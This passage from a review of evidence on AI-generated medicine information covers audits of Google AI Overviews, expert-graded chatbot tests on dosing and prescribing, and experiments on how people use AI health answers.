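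Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Asking when a museum opened is like looking up a fact on a drug label, because the answer is the same for everyone. Such questions are a poor test of whether an overview can fit a dose to a person. But many of the test's facts are obscure, while basic facts about a common drug appear on thousands of pages. The 91% figure could therefore be too high or too low for drug questions, depending on the type of question.

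### Conflicting answers on one page

Hu and colleagues checked whether an overview agreed with the featured snippet, a box on the same Google results page with a passage taken directly from a website. This meant they did not have to decide which answers were right.

They drew their questions from a public collection of 10.4 million real Bing searches and ran them on April 8 and 9, 2025. Both an overview and a snippet appeared on 322 results pages. People who compared the two answers found them inconsistent in about a third of cases. When they compared only the parts Google had highlighted, which may be all a hurried reader sees, the share rose to 41%.

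Flat contradictions were rare, at 1.8%. The most common problem was mismatched numbers, found in 18.7% of the pairs. For questions beginning with "how" and an adjective or adverb, such as "how much" or "how often", the rate was 34.2%. Dosing questions often take this form, so the result is worrying, although most of the "how" questions in this group were not about medicines.

The definition of inconsistency was broad. One pair counted as a mismatch because the time for baby acne to clear up was a few weeks or months in the overview and a few days to a couple of weeks in the snippet. A mismatch also doesn't show which answer is wrong, and it may be the snippet. The 33% figure is best understood as how often a reader would see two answers that don't match, not as an error rate for overviews.

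One of the published examples involves a drug, with a search on whether a pregnant woman can take Alka-Seltzer. According to the overview, she should generally avoid it because it contains aspirin, and the risks include premature birth. The snippet described it as a common heartburn medicine but added that pregnant patients may need to avoid an ingredient unless their provider prescribes it. A reader who saw only the start of the snippet might have taken the tablets, so the overview seems to have been safer in this case.

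The same researchers looked for advice to consult a health professional and found it in 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets. These rates are low for pregnancy and infant care, but there is no agreed standard for which answers need such advice. A parent who asks when babies start eating cereal, for example, may not need a doctor. Overviews included explicit advice more often, 13% to 21% of the time, for a set of yes-or-no questions about whether something is safe.

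Google also puts a general warning below its overviews. According to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, the company didn't dispute that health disclaimers are missing when people first see the advice, or that they appear below it in smaller, lighter type. Someone who reads only the first few lines to find a dose could miss them.

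### The Guardian investigation and Google's removals

The most visible change to health summaries followed a newspaper investigation. In early January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that Google's AI overviews were putting people at risk. The newspaper's journalists had run various health searches and shown the results to charities and medical experts.

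One overview included advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods. An official at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said that following the advice could leave patients too weak for treatment. Another overview wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind criticized summaries about psychosis and eating disorders.

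Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, that the overviews linked to reputable sources, and that the "vast majority" of overviews were factual and helpful. Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* reports that Google also argued that the right advice on fatty foods for pancreatic cancer depends on the patient, and that the overview went into more detail about types of fat.

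Google and The Guardian could both be right about most of this. Journalists who look for bad answers can prove they exist, but a handful of examples doesn't give an error rate. Google's claim about the vast majority of overviews doesn't cover how much harm the others do. The reporters found that repeating a search could produce a different summary, which makes old examples hard to check. Researchers who save every page in full, as the academic teams did, can at least settle arguments about missing context.

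The case closest to a dosing question involved liver blood tests. Overviews gave normal ranges without accounting for things like age, sex and ethnicity, so someone with serious liver disease might have thought their results were fine. Many summaries about doses could fail in the same way.

By January 11, Google had stopped showing overviews for two of these searches, which asked for the normal range for "liver blood tests" and for "liver function tests". Gizmodo checked two days later and still found no overview for either. In effect, Google had gone from making these answers unavoidable to withholding them.

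At first, rewording the question was enough to get around the removal. TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) reports that The Guardian still got summaries when it searched for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" ("lft" stands for liver function test). According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), a British Liver Trust representative noted that such small changes still brought up the same misleading information. Particle.news' *Google Removes AI Overviews for Select Health Searches After Safety Probe* reports that later checks found the reworded searches had also lost their summaries. Google declined to discuss individual removals, so it isn't known whether it blocked more phrases or changed something broader.

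Blocking phrases one by one would work badly for medicines. A parent who wants the dose of ibuprofen for a baby might type "infant ibuprofen dose", "how much Motrin for 6 month old" or "baby Advil chart", or misspell any of these. To reliably withhold answers on infant dosing, Google would need a filter that recognizes the question however it is worded.

An experiment by Hu and colleagues shows that a small change in wording can affect whether an overview appears. They wrote 157 yes-or-no questions in three versions, such as "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" Overviews appeared for about 86% of the neutral questions, 87% of the "unsafe" questions and 76% of the "safe" questions. But among the 118 questions for which all three versions produced an overview, the researchers found no significant link between the tone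 of the question and the tone of the answer.

In the code of the results pages, the team also found 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. These were worse on average than the visible ones. Of the hidden overviews, 16% were of low relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and only 31% agreed with the featured snippet, compared with 67%. The hidden overviews often included anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content.

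So Google can already hold back a summary after its model has written it. In principle, it could filter drug summaries one by one this way instead of withholding them all. But the researchers could see only which overviews Google had hidden, not why, and the sensitivity of the topic may have mattered more than the quality of the answer.

### The missing audit of drug questions

No published audit appears to have tested Google's overviews on drug questions alone. The closest work on a live search product is *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, which tested Microsoft's Copilot with 180 questions in Japanese about whether 30 dietary supplements help with six conditions, including diabetes and high blood pressure. The questions didn't cover doses or interactions. Andrikyan, Sametinger and Kosfeld (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search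 engines*, asked Copilot about common medicines, but they tested it as a chatbot, so their results belong with the expert-graded tests.

An audit of drug questions could be simpler than one of general health questions, because researchers could check many of the answers against the drug label. They could write questions in each of the six classes, using brand names and everyday language, and search for them on several days. They could then grade each summary against the label separately for several imaginary patients, such as a healthy 40-year-old and an 80-year-old with weak kidneys, because a dose that suits one may not suit the other.

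The audit would need to be large. If 300 independently sampled summaries contained no dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because a sample that size would miss errors at that rate 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testing six classes separately to this standard would take 1,800 summaries. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 summaries per class, and even that rate would mean 100 dangerous answers per million searches. Researchers would also need to ask different questions, because repeated answers to the same question are likely to share the same mistakes.

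Even an audit of this size couldn't count injuries, because outside researchers see only the results page. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the company's platform and users have no channel for reporting it. Google could connect a summary to the person's later searches, including any for overdose symptoms or a poison centre.

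## Expert-graded tests of drug answers

Researchers have tested chatbots on drug questions much more often than they have audited search summaries. In most of these tests, researchers ask the chatbot a fixed list of questions, each in a new conversation, and save the answers. Pharmacists or physicians then grade each answer's accuracy and completeness against a reference source, such as a drug label or a professional database. Some also judge what could happen to a patient who followed the advice.

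A chatbot's answers can be accurate but incomplete. Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, divided each answer and each reference text into single statements. Completeness was the share of reference statements that the answer covered. Accuracy was the average grade of the matching statements, with 100% for true, 50% for partly true and 0% for false. An answer that covered five of eight reference statements, four correctly and one partly correctly, would score 5/8, or 62.5%, for completeness and (4 × 100 + 50)/5, or 90%, for accuracy.

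The answer would still score 90% for accuracy even if one of the three missing statements was the most important warning. It could also include a false statement without losing points if the reference didn't cover that subject, because the graders scored only statements they could match to it.

### Copilot and 50 common drugs

Andrikyan and colleagues published an early test of this kind in October 2024. They asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot ten common patient questions about each of the 50 drugs prescribed most often in the United States in 2020, such as what the drug is for, how to take it and who should avoid it. They checked the answers against drugs.com, a medicines website for patients and professionals. Copilot's answers averaged 88.7% for accuracy and 76.7% for completeness.

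How complete the answers were depended heavily on the question. According to BMJ Group's *Don't rely on AI chatbots for accurate, safe drug information, patients warned*, completeness averaged only 23% for "What do I have to consider when taking the drug?" A patient who asks such a broad question probably doesn't know which warnings to ask about. The answers also required, on average, a university education to read.

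Seven experts in medication safety then rated the possible harm from 20 of Copilot's 500 answers, which the researchers had picked because they were inaccurate or incomplete, or looked dangerous. The experts rated 22% as capable of causing severe harm or death, 42% as capable of mild or moderate harm, and 36% as harmless. Because of how the 20 were picked, these percentages don't apply to all 500 answers. If none of the other 480 could cause severe harm or death, the share among all 500 would be 0.22 × 20/500, or just under 1%, but it could be higher, since the experts didn't rate those 480.

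The 22% also describes only how severe the harm could be. The experts rated likelihood on a separate scale, judging harm highly likely in 3% of cases and moderately likely in 29%. These percentages are presumably shares of the 140 individual ratings (seven experts times 20 answers), because 22% of 20 answers is 4.4, which is not a whole number.

Most other early tests used models that are now obsolete. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information* (Al-Arkee, Falade and Paudyal, 2026) reviewed 14 studies from before February 2025, eight of which used ChatGPT 3.5. Their scores are a poor guide to current chatbots, but a few early studies, unlike many later ones, compared chatbots with what people would otherwise use. In one study from the review, researchers put 200 questions from hospital staff to an older chatbot and to traditional drug databases, and the databases gave safer and more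 complete answers. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians with ChatGPT 3.5 on real questions about drug treatment in 2023, and the physicians did better.

### Accurate answers with missing warnings

Sametinger and colleagues, including Andrikyan, used a similar method for cancer drugs that patients take at home. In June 2024 they tested Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They asked four questions about each of 20 drugs, asked each question three times, and compared the answers with fact sheets that a German hospital uses when caring for these patients.

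Copilot's answers averaged 92.7% for accuracy but 60.2% for completeness, and Gemini's averaged 97.6% and 69.3%. The chatbots did about as well on recently approved drugs as on common ones. Both were most accurate but least complete when asked what precautions to take. Accuracy scores are therefore least informative for questions about precautions, where a missing warning could do the most harm.

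Some of the recorded errors depended on the choice of reference. The European label for trametinib said to store the tablets at room temperature, while the American label said to refrigerate them. The researchers had set their connection to appear to come from New York, and they received the American advice. That answer counted as wrong because the fact sheets followed the European label. An American patient should have followed the advice, but a German patient who did so would have stored the drug incorrectly.

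Gemini gave no answer on nine occasions, across five questions. It answered four of those questions on at least one of the three attempts. So it was already withholding some drug answers in 2024, but too inconsistently for a patient to know which questions it would answer.

Questions from professionals were harder. In *A real‐world analysis of AI chatbot performance for medicines information enquiries*, Yorkston, Borrie and Chin (2026) tested Copilot and Gemini on 20 questions that a New Zealand medicines information service had already answered. In January 2024, only four of Copilot's answers and two of Gemini's were complete enough to start managing the patient with no risk of harm. Most of the others were incomplete, though none carried a high risk. There was no significant improvement in a second round in May 2024.

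In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, Pornwattanakavee, Leelakanok and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini and Copilot on 76 questions that members of the public had posted in Thai on medical websites and social media. They ran the test on March 1, 2025, and pharmacists graded each answer from 0 to 2 for correctness, completeness and risk. GPT-4o gave the most fully correct answers, but these were only about half of its total.

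All three chatbots did well on general product information and poorly on treatment for children, herbal and dietary supplements, and identifying a drug from its description. They also struggled with pharmacy law and the available forms of a drug. Each category had only four questions, so a single answer changes its score by 25 percentage points, and the ranking of categories is uncertain. Some of the weakness may be specific to Thailand, where drugs have local brand names and Thai-language sources are scarce.

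The most dangerous answers concerned pregnancy and breastfeeding. Each of the three chatbots gave one high-risk answer in this category, and none advised contraception during treatment with a drug that requires it. This omission could harm a fetus.

The pharmacists also repeated one question from each category after one, seven and 14 days. The answers stayed the same, including the wrong ones, so a patient who doubted a wrong answer and asked again would usually have received the same error.

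### Deciding whether to take another dose

When someone asks a chatbot whether they can take more of a painkiller, the chatbot has to apply the label's rules to what they have already taken. Adults can take two 500 mg caplets of Extra Strength Tylenol every six hours, but no more than six caplets in 24 hours. Someone who takes two caplets at 8 a.m., 2 p.m. and 8 p.m. has reached the 24-hour limit and has to wait until 8 a.m. to take more, even though six hours will have passed since the last dose by 2 a.m.

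*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes DoseBench, a test of 230 questions about whether someone can take another dose of acetaminophen or ibuprofen. Most of the questions came from public Reddit discussions. Two people independently used the drug labels to mark each proposed dose as allowed, prohibited or impossible to judge without more information, and they agreed on 222. Eight models answered every question five times, and each model's most common answer to a question counted.

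The table shows the 2026 results for three of OpenAI's models, from oldest to newest.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.6-terra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions answered correctly (230) | 54.3% | 62.2% | 54.8% |
| Allowed doses approved (74) | 87.8% | 77.0% | 51.4% |
| Prohibited doses rejected (114) | 49.1% | 50.0% | 48.2% |
| Prohibited doses approved (114) | 48.2% | 22.8% | 14.9% |
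| Missing information recognized (42) | 9.5% | 69.0% | 78.6% |

GPT-5.6-terra, the newest model, has about the same overall accuracy as GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, but its errors are much less dangerous. It approved 15% of the prohibited doses, compared with 48% for GPT-4o-mini, but was no better at rejecting them. In most of the cases where the older model would have approved a prohibited dose, the newer one answered that it didn't have enough information. It also approved far fewer of the allowed doses.

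At most 69% of each model's approvals were right. GPT-5.6-terra approved 38 allowed doses and 17 prohibited ones, while GPT-5.4-mini approved 57 allowed doses and 26 prohibited ones. The newer model approved fewer doses, but its approvals were no more reliable. Both models fall below even the 75% threshold for errors that do only three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Real users might do better than this, because half of the test's questions were about prohibited doses and people may ask about allowed doses more often. Breaking the label's rules also doesn't always cause injury. For example, the label limit for Extra Strength Tylenol is 3,000 mg a day, below the general maximum of 4,000 mg. But some of the approvals were serious mistakes. GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg of acetaminophen at once, twice a day, because it checked the total against the daily maximum and ignored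 the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

The researchers then gave the models the label facts, as a search system might after finding the right page. GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 67.0%, but it approved as many prohibited doses as before, and its recognition of missing information fell from 78.6% to 66.7%. GPT-5.4-mini's recognition of missing information fell from 69.0% to 33.3%, and it approved more prohibited doses. Having the rules seems to have made the models too ready to apply them, even without the time of the person's last dose.

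Giving the models a checklist covering strength, timing, earlier doses and missing information had the opposite effect. GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but its accuracy fell to 30.9%, slightly worse than answering yes to everything. Combining the checklist with the label facts gave a better balance, with GPT-5.6-terra getting 62.2% right and approving 12.3% of the prohibited doses.

Traditional software isn't an easy replacement. The researchers wrote a simple program that extracted doses and times from a question and applied the label's rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions, and it got about a third of those right. A form with separate boxes for the product, the dose and the time might work better, because the software wouldn't have to interpret everyday language.

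Hospital doctors give potassium to patients who have too little of it, but a small dosing error can stop the heart. *Don't stop the heart* tested GPT-5-chat on 20 potassium cases, three times each. The model's average accuracy was 45%, and it rose to 65% when the researchers supplied a panel's dosing rules. The model expressed high confidence in every answer. Its answers were graded against the panel's, but clinicians from outside the panel agreed with the panel's recommendations in only about two thirds of the cases they reviewed, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been choices that other doctors would make.

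Companies have begun to sell tools that check doses. In research by Doximity, which makes AI tools for clinicians, the company's new dose-checking tool did better than general models (Hughes, 2026, *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*). Doximity benefits from this result, so its research is weaker evidence than the independent tests, but those tests do support its claim that general models make dosing errors.

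### Matching a drug to a patient

To answer questions about drug interactions or kidney problems, a model must connect facts about a drug with facts about a person. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,547 multiple-choice questions based on the records of 584 hospital patients. Each question gave a patient's history, allergies, test results and earlier treatment, and asked which drugs to prescribe next, at what doses, and how to give them. The researchers designed the wrong options to suit a slightly different patient, such as one without a penicillin allergy.

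A model got full credit on a question only if it chose every correct option and no others. In results published in May 2026, GPT-4o did this for 21.7% of the questions, GPT-5 for 48.7% and GPT-5.4 for 47.9%. OpenAI's models improved a lot from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5. Gemini 3.1 Pro got full credit on 46.1% of the questions, though it scored highest on a measure that gives credit for partly correct choices.

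The answer key is what the hospital's doctors prescribed, but another drug might sometimes have been acceptable. To check this, a physician reviewed 95 of the options marked wrong and found 96.8% of them clearly inappropriate for the patient.

Some mistakes involved facts stated outright in the patient's record. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a blood thinner closely related to heparin, for a patient whose record listed a heparin allergy. When the researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, the model corrected 85.4% of the allergy errors. Avoiding other mistakes required a further step of reasoning. GPT-5.4 chose intravenous magnesium, which the kidneys clear, for a patient whose high creatinine showed poor kidney function.

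Connecting a chatbot to medical records therefore isn't enough, because the model still has to identify a kidney test result and work out how it affects the dose. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche's results for patients with weak kidneys suggest the same difficulty.

RxEval doesn't directly test the interaction questions that people type into a search box. These questions usually name two drugs and give no patient history, so the model has less information to overlook but also less to base an answer on. Of the four questions about cancer drugs, Gemini 1.5 Flash had its lowest average accuracy in June 2024 on the one about interactions with other drugs and food.

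### Tools built for clinicians

Specialist medical tools can give dangerous answers about drugs even though they search the medical literature. OpenEvidence is one of the most widely used, and the company claims that almost two thirds of American physicians actively use it. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked it questions about drug treatment. OpenEvidence recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medicine and answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarizing research that didn't apply.

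The miscarriage answer shows that an AI tool can cite a real source for a wrong recommendation. A physician who checked only that the cited study existed would have missed the error. The librarians' notice WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026) points out that research on AI accuracy has mostly overlooked errors in how these tools summarize their sources. Such examples show that these errors occur even in tools that are built for professionals and cite their sources, but not how common they are.

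Specialist tools don't consistently beat general models either. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a comparison by researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all outperformed two specialist tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 100 questions from physicians about medicines and other topics. The grading criteria included correctness, completeness and avoidance of harm.

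A later test called NOHARM produced a different ranking. Fortune (2026) describes it as an independent benchmark, released in mid-July 2026, that included OpenEvidence, Doximity's assistant, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. According to Doximity, its assistant outperformed the other three on 1,100 clinical scenarios. Both tests cover medicine in general, so neither shows which tool a person should trust for dosing.

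### Misleading questions and missing caveats

A study published in BMJ Open in April 2026 found a much worse result. In February 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026) also reports the overall finding.

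The researchers wrote questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* gives the example of asking how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. A good answer has to reject the assumption in the question before discussing any amount. This is a useful test because people also make false assumptions when they ask about medicines, such as that an antibiotic will cure their cold. But the 49.6% figure isn't an error rate for ordinary drug questions, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may have overestimated how common bad answers are.

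Results for more ordinary questions were better, though still poor. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a test in which Draelos and colleagues asked four older chatbots questions from patients seeking medical advice. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama.

In the BMJ Open study, the five chatbots tested in early 2025 were consistently confident in their answers and gave few caveats or disclaimers. They refused only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. Because the test covered a single month, it can't show whether medical disclaimers have become rarer over time.

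How much this matters depends on the type of warning. Standard advice to see a doctor would have earned little credit in the Thai study, where the missing advice was to use contraception with a particular drug. A patient who reads the specific warning learns what to do and why. If a chatbot adds the same general disclaimer to every answer, people can't use it to tell a risky question from a safe one.

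### Errors in each class of question

The tests suggest that errors differ by class of drug question. There is little direct evidence for the last three classes, so for those the table gives the error that seems most likely from results on similar questions.

| Class | Main or most likely error | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up a label fact | A missing precaution, or a fact from another country's label | Cancer drug study |
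| Calculating a dose | A rule applied wrongly, or a gap filled by assumption | DoseBench and the potassium test |
| Interactions | A fact about the patient overlooked | RxEval |
| Missed doses | Elapsed time ignored or assumed | Timing questions in DoseBench |
| Changing or stopping a prescribed drug | A missing warning or a misapplied study | Incomplete answers about precautions; OpenEvidence study |
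| Suspected overdose | Reassurance when the amount or time is unknown | False approvals in DoseBench |

The overdose row is the least certain. A model that wrongly approves another painkiller may still recognize an emergency when someone describes one, and most of Google's overviews in the Northwestern audit referred people appropriately. Researchers would need to test questions from people who don't realize they have taken an overdose and so won't use the word.

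Newer models have improved most at avoiding confident approval of a prohibited dose and at choosing drugs from a full patient record. It is less clear whether they also leave out fewer warnings, because the studies that graded completeness tested much older models. The cancer drug study appeared two years after its tests, and the New Zealand study more than two years after its first round. Companies had replaced the models several times by then. A company could get evidence about the model it is using by running the same questions on each new version and having pharmacists grade only the answers that changed.

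## Experiments on what people do with AI answers

Pharmacists who grade a chatbot's answer judge the text, but patients are affected by the dose they actually take. They can take a medicine unsafely even if the model has the facts right. A man who asks about ibuprofen may not mention his blood thinner because he thinks of it as his heart tablet. Someone who reads "two caplets every six hours, no more than six a day" may remember only the first half and take eight in a day. Other people read a correct warning and keep taking the tablets as before, perhaps because they have never had trouble with them.

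Experiments can show how often this happens. Researchers give some people AI answers, leave others with their usual sources, and compare what the two groups decide. Audits and expert-graded tests mostly lack that comparison.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 British adults online between August and October 2024.

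Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which facts mattered. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors listed the conditions that counted as relevant.

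The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without a person in between.

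| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People who used the models did much worse than the models alone, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if 33% of the people who used the models named a relevant condition, about 46% of the control group would have done so.

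The control group directly measures what people do without an AI answer, which the earlier calculations called u. In these scenarios, people without a chatbot did at least as well as people with one.

### How people lost the right answer

GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only 65.7% of the time in conversation with participants, a drop of 29 percentage points. The rate in participants' final answers was at least another 31 points lower.

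Missing facts explain part of the earlier loss. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only some of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Two people who used GPT-4o for the brain bleed scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Leaving kidney disease out of a drug question could change the answer just as much.

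The later loss had more to do with choosing among suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Participants were barely able to pick out the better suggestions, as 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were right. Readers have less room for this error when an answer gives one dose, but they still have to choose when it lists separate doses for infants, children and people with weak kidneys.

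Newer models may do better at getting the facts. OpenAI says its recent models are better at getting missing information from users, and the question "Did it start suddenly?" might have led to the same advice for both headache sufferers. It is less clear whether a better model would make people follow the right suggestion. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but don't know whether people using them will make better decisions.

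The researchers' own results are a reason for doubt, because tests without real people poorly predicted how people would do. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time, compared with 43.0% for the human participants overall, and their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. So a company can't use a model's score on DoseBench, the test about taking another dose of a painkiller, to determine how many people would take the wrong dose after using the model.

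Participants' opinions of the chatbots were also a poor guide to whether the chatbots helped. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, although their decisions were no more accurate. A company that chose its default from satisfaction ratings could easily miss this lack of improvement.

The trial tested choices about care rather than dosing, and the participants were acting out someone else's illness. A parent with a feverish child might describe the problem more carefully than a paid volunteer, or less carefully because of stress. Many dosing questions need fewer facts than a diagnosis, but a person can misread a dose by a factor of ten, an error with no equivalent on a five-point scale of care.

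### Ready-made advice

For a German trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues took 27 descriptions of symptoms that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. In March 2024, 600 people without professional medical training each read one and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the problem themselves. Then they saw advice on the case from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. The researchers had already entered the symptoms, so participants could not leave out facts and only had to read the result.

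Advice from Ada, a symptom checker, raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT's advice, the share barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%. Medical advice from software can therefore improve decisions, depending on the software. Ada was among the most accurate symptom checkers in earlier tests and had solved 19 of the 27 cases.

The researchers also interviewed 24 people who used one of the two systems. Some complained about generic replies or found the amount of information overwhelming. Some accepted a recommendation because it fitted what they already believed, and such advice doesn't correct mistakes. These comments suggest that a short, specific answer could help more than a thorough one, although in the audits, short answers about health often left out warnings.

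Both trials used models from 2024 or earlier, and neither covered medicines. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* reports a randomized experiment that did, with pharmacists from two hospitals. They reviewed written patient cases both with and without a model's output, at least a day apart, and the researchers randomized which came first. This is a good way to test a tool for professionals, but pharmacists know which facts about a patient matter and can recognize an odd dose, so the results don't show how patients would do with the same output at home.

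### Links and stated trust

Search companies put links beside AI answers so that readers can check them. Experiments suggest that the links make people trust the answers a little more, whether or not they check.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Each person saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some participants got citations relevant to the answer, while others got citations taken at random from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

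Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for the participants' backgrounds, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13 (0.394 − 0.268), so people responded somewhat to the quality of the sources. All these effects are small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was more than two points.

Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), by moving the mouse over a citation to see its address. They trusted these answers less than the ones they didn't check. People who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it, so this doesn't prove that checking lowers trust. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as others trusted answers with no citations.

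Hovering over a link is also a weak form of checking, because the address doesn't show what the page says about a dose. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a browser extension that gives a better measure by recording which pages participants open while they work on a question.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. They showed participants the text of real Google AI Overviews for nine searches, mostly on public policy, and varied what appeared around it. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale that combined accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness.

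Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points. Swapping one link for a broken or irrelevant one made no detectable difference to trust, even though participants with links spent about six seconds longer on each answer. Ding and colleagues did find lower trust in random citations, but every citation in their experiment was irrelevant, which is easier to notice than one bad link among several.

The search closest to a drug question was "how often do adults need vaccines". Google's overview recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, but the page it cited recommended boosters for a much wider range of ages. A 50-year-old who believed the overview might have skipped a booster. Links had no significant effect on trust for this search, so the average effect may not apply to medicines.

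Neither experiment measured decisions, so an increase of 0.09 points on a seven-point scale could mean that almost nobody changes what they do, or that a few people take a dose they would otherwise have questioned. The results do show that adding links isn't enough to make readers notice bad sources.

### Answers that voice doubt

An AI system could tell readers that its answer may be wrong. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this by measuring what people decided as well as what they said about the system.

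In September 2023, 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine, using any resources they liked. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers based these answers on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were right. For one group, half of the AI answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers got a phrase, so the phrases didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

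The study reports how often people agreed with the AI and how often they were correct. From these rates, we can estimate how often people's answers matched the AI's when it was right (a) and when it was wrong (b). Because half of the AI's answers were right, overall agreement equals (a + b)/2 and overall accuracy equals (a + 1 − b)/2. For example, if agreement is 80.9% and accuracy is 63.9%, a is about 95% and b is about 67%.

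| Group | People's accuracy | Matched the AI when it was right (estimate) | Matched the AI when it was wrong (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 83% | 34% |
| AI answers without doubt | 63.9% | 95% | 67% |
| Doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure") | 72.8% | 98% | 52% |
| Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear") | 67.9% | 96% | 60% |

People who saw the AI's confident wrong answer reached that answer about two thirds of the time, compared with about a third of the time for people who worked without the AI. Both figures are rough, because the published percentages come from a statistical model and aren't simple averages. One likely reason for the difference is that only 19% of the people who saw the AI's answer said they had done their own internet search, compared with 93% of those without AI.

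An AI that is wrong half the time will obviously lower people's accuracy, but the estimates also suggest how often it would have to be right to help. Seeing a right answer raised accuracy by about 12 points (95 − 83), while seeing a wrong one lowered it by about 33 (67 − 34). If those effects stayed the same, the AI would have to be right about 73% of the time for people to do better with it than without it, or about 54% if it expressed doubt in the first person. Both figures treat all mistakes as equally bad, so the required accuracy for a dose of warfarin should be much higher.

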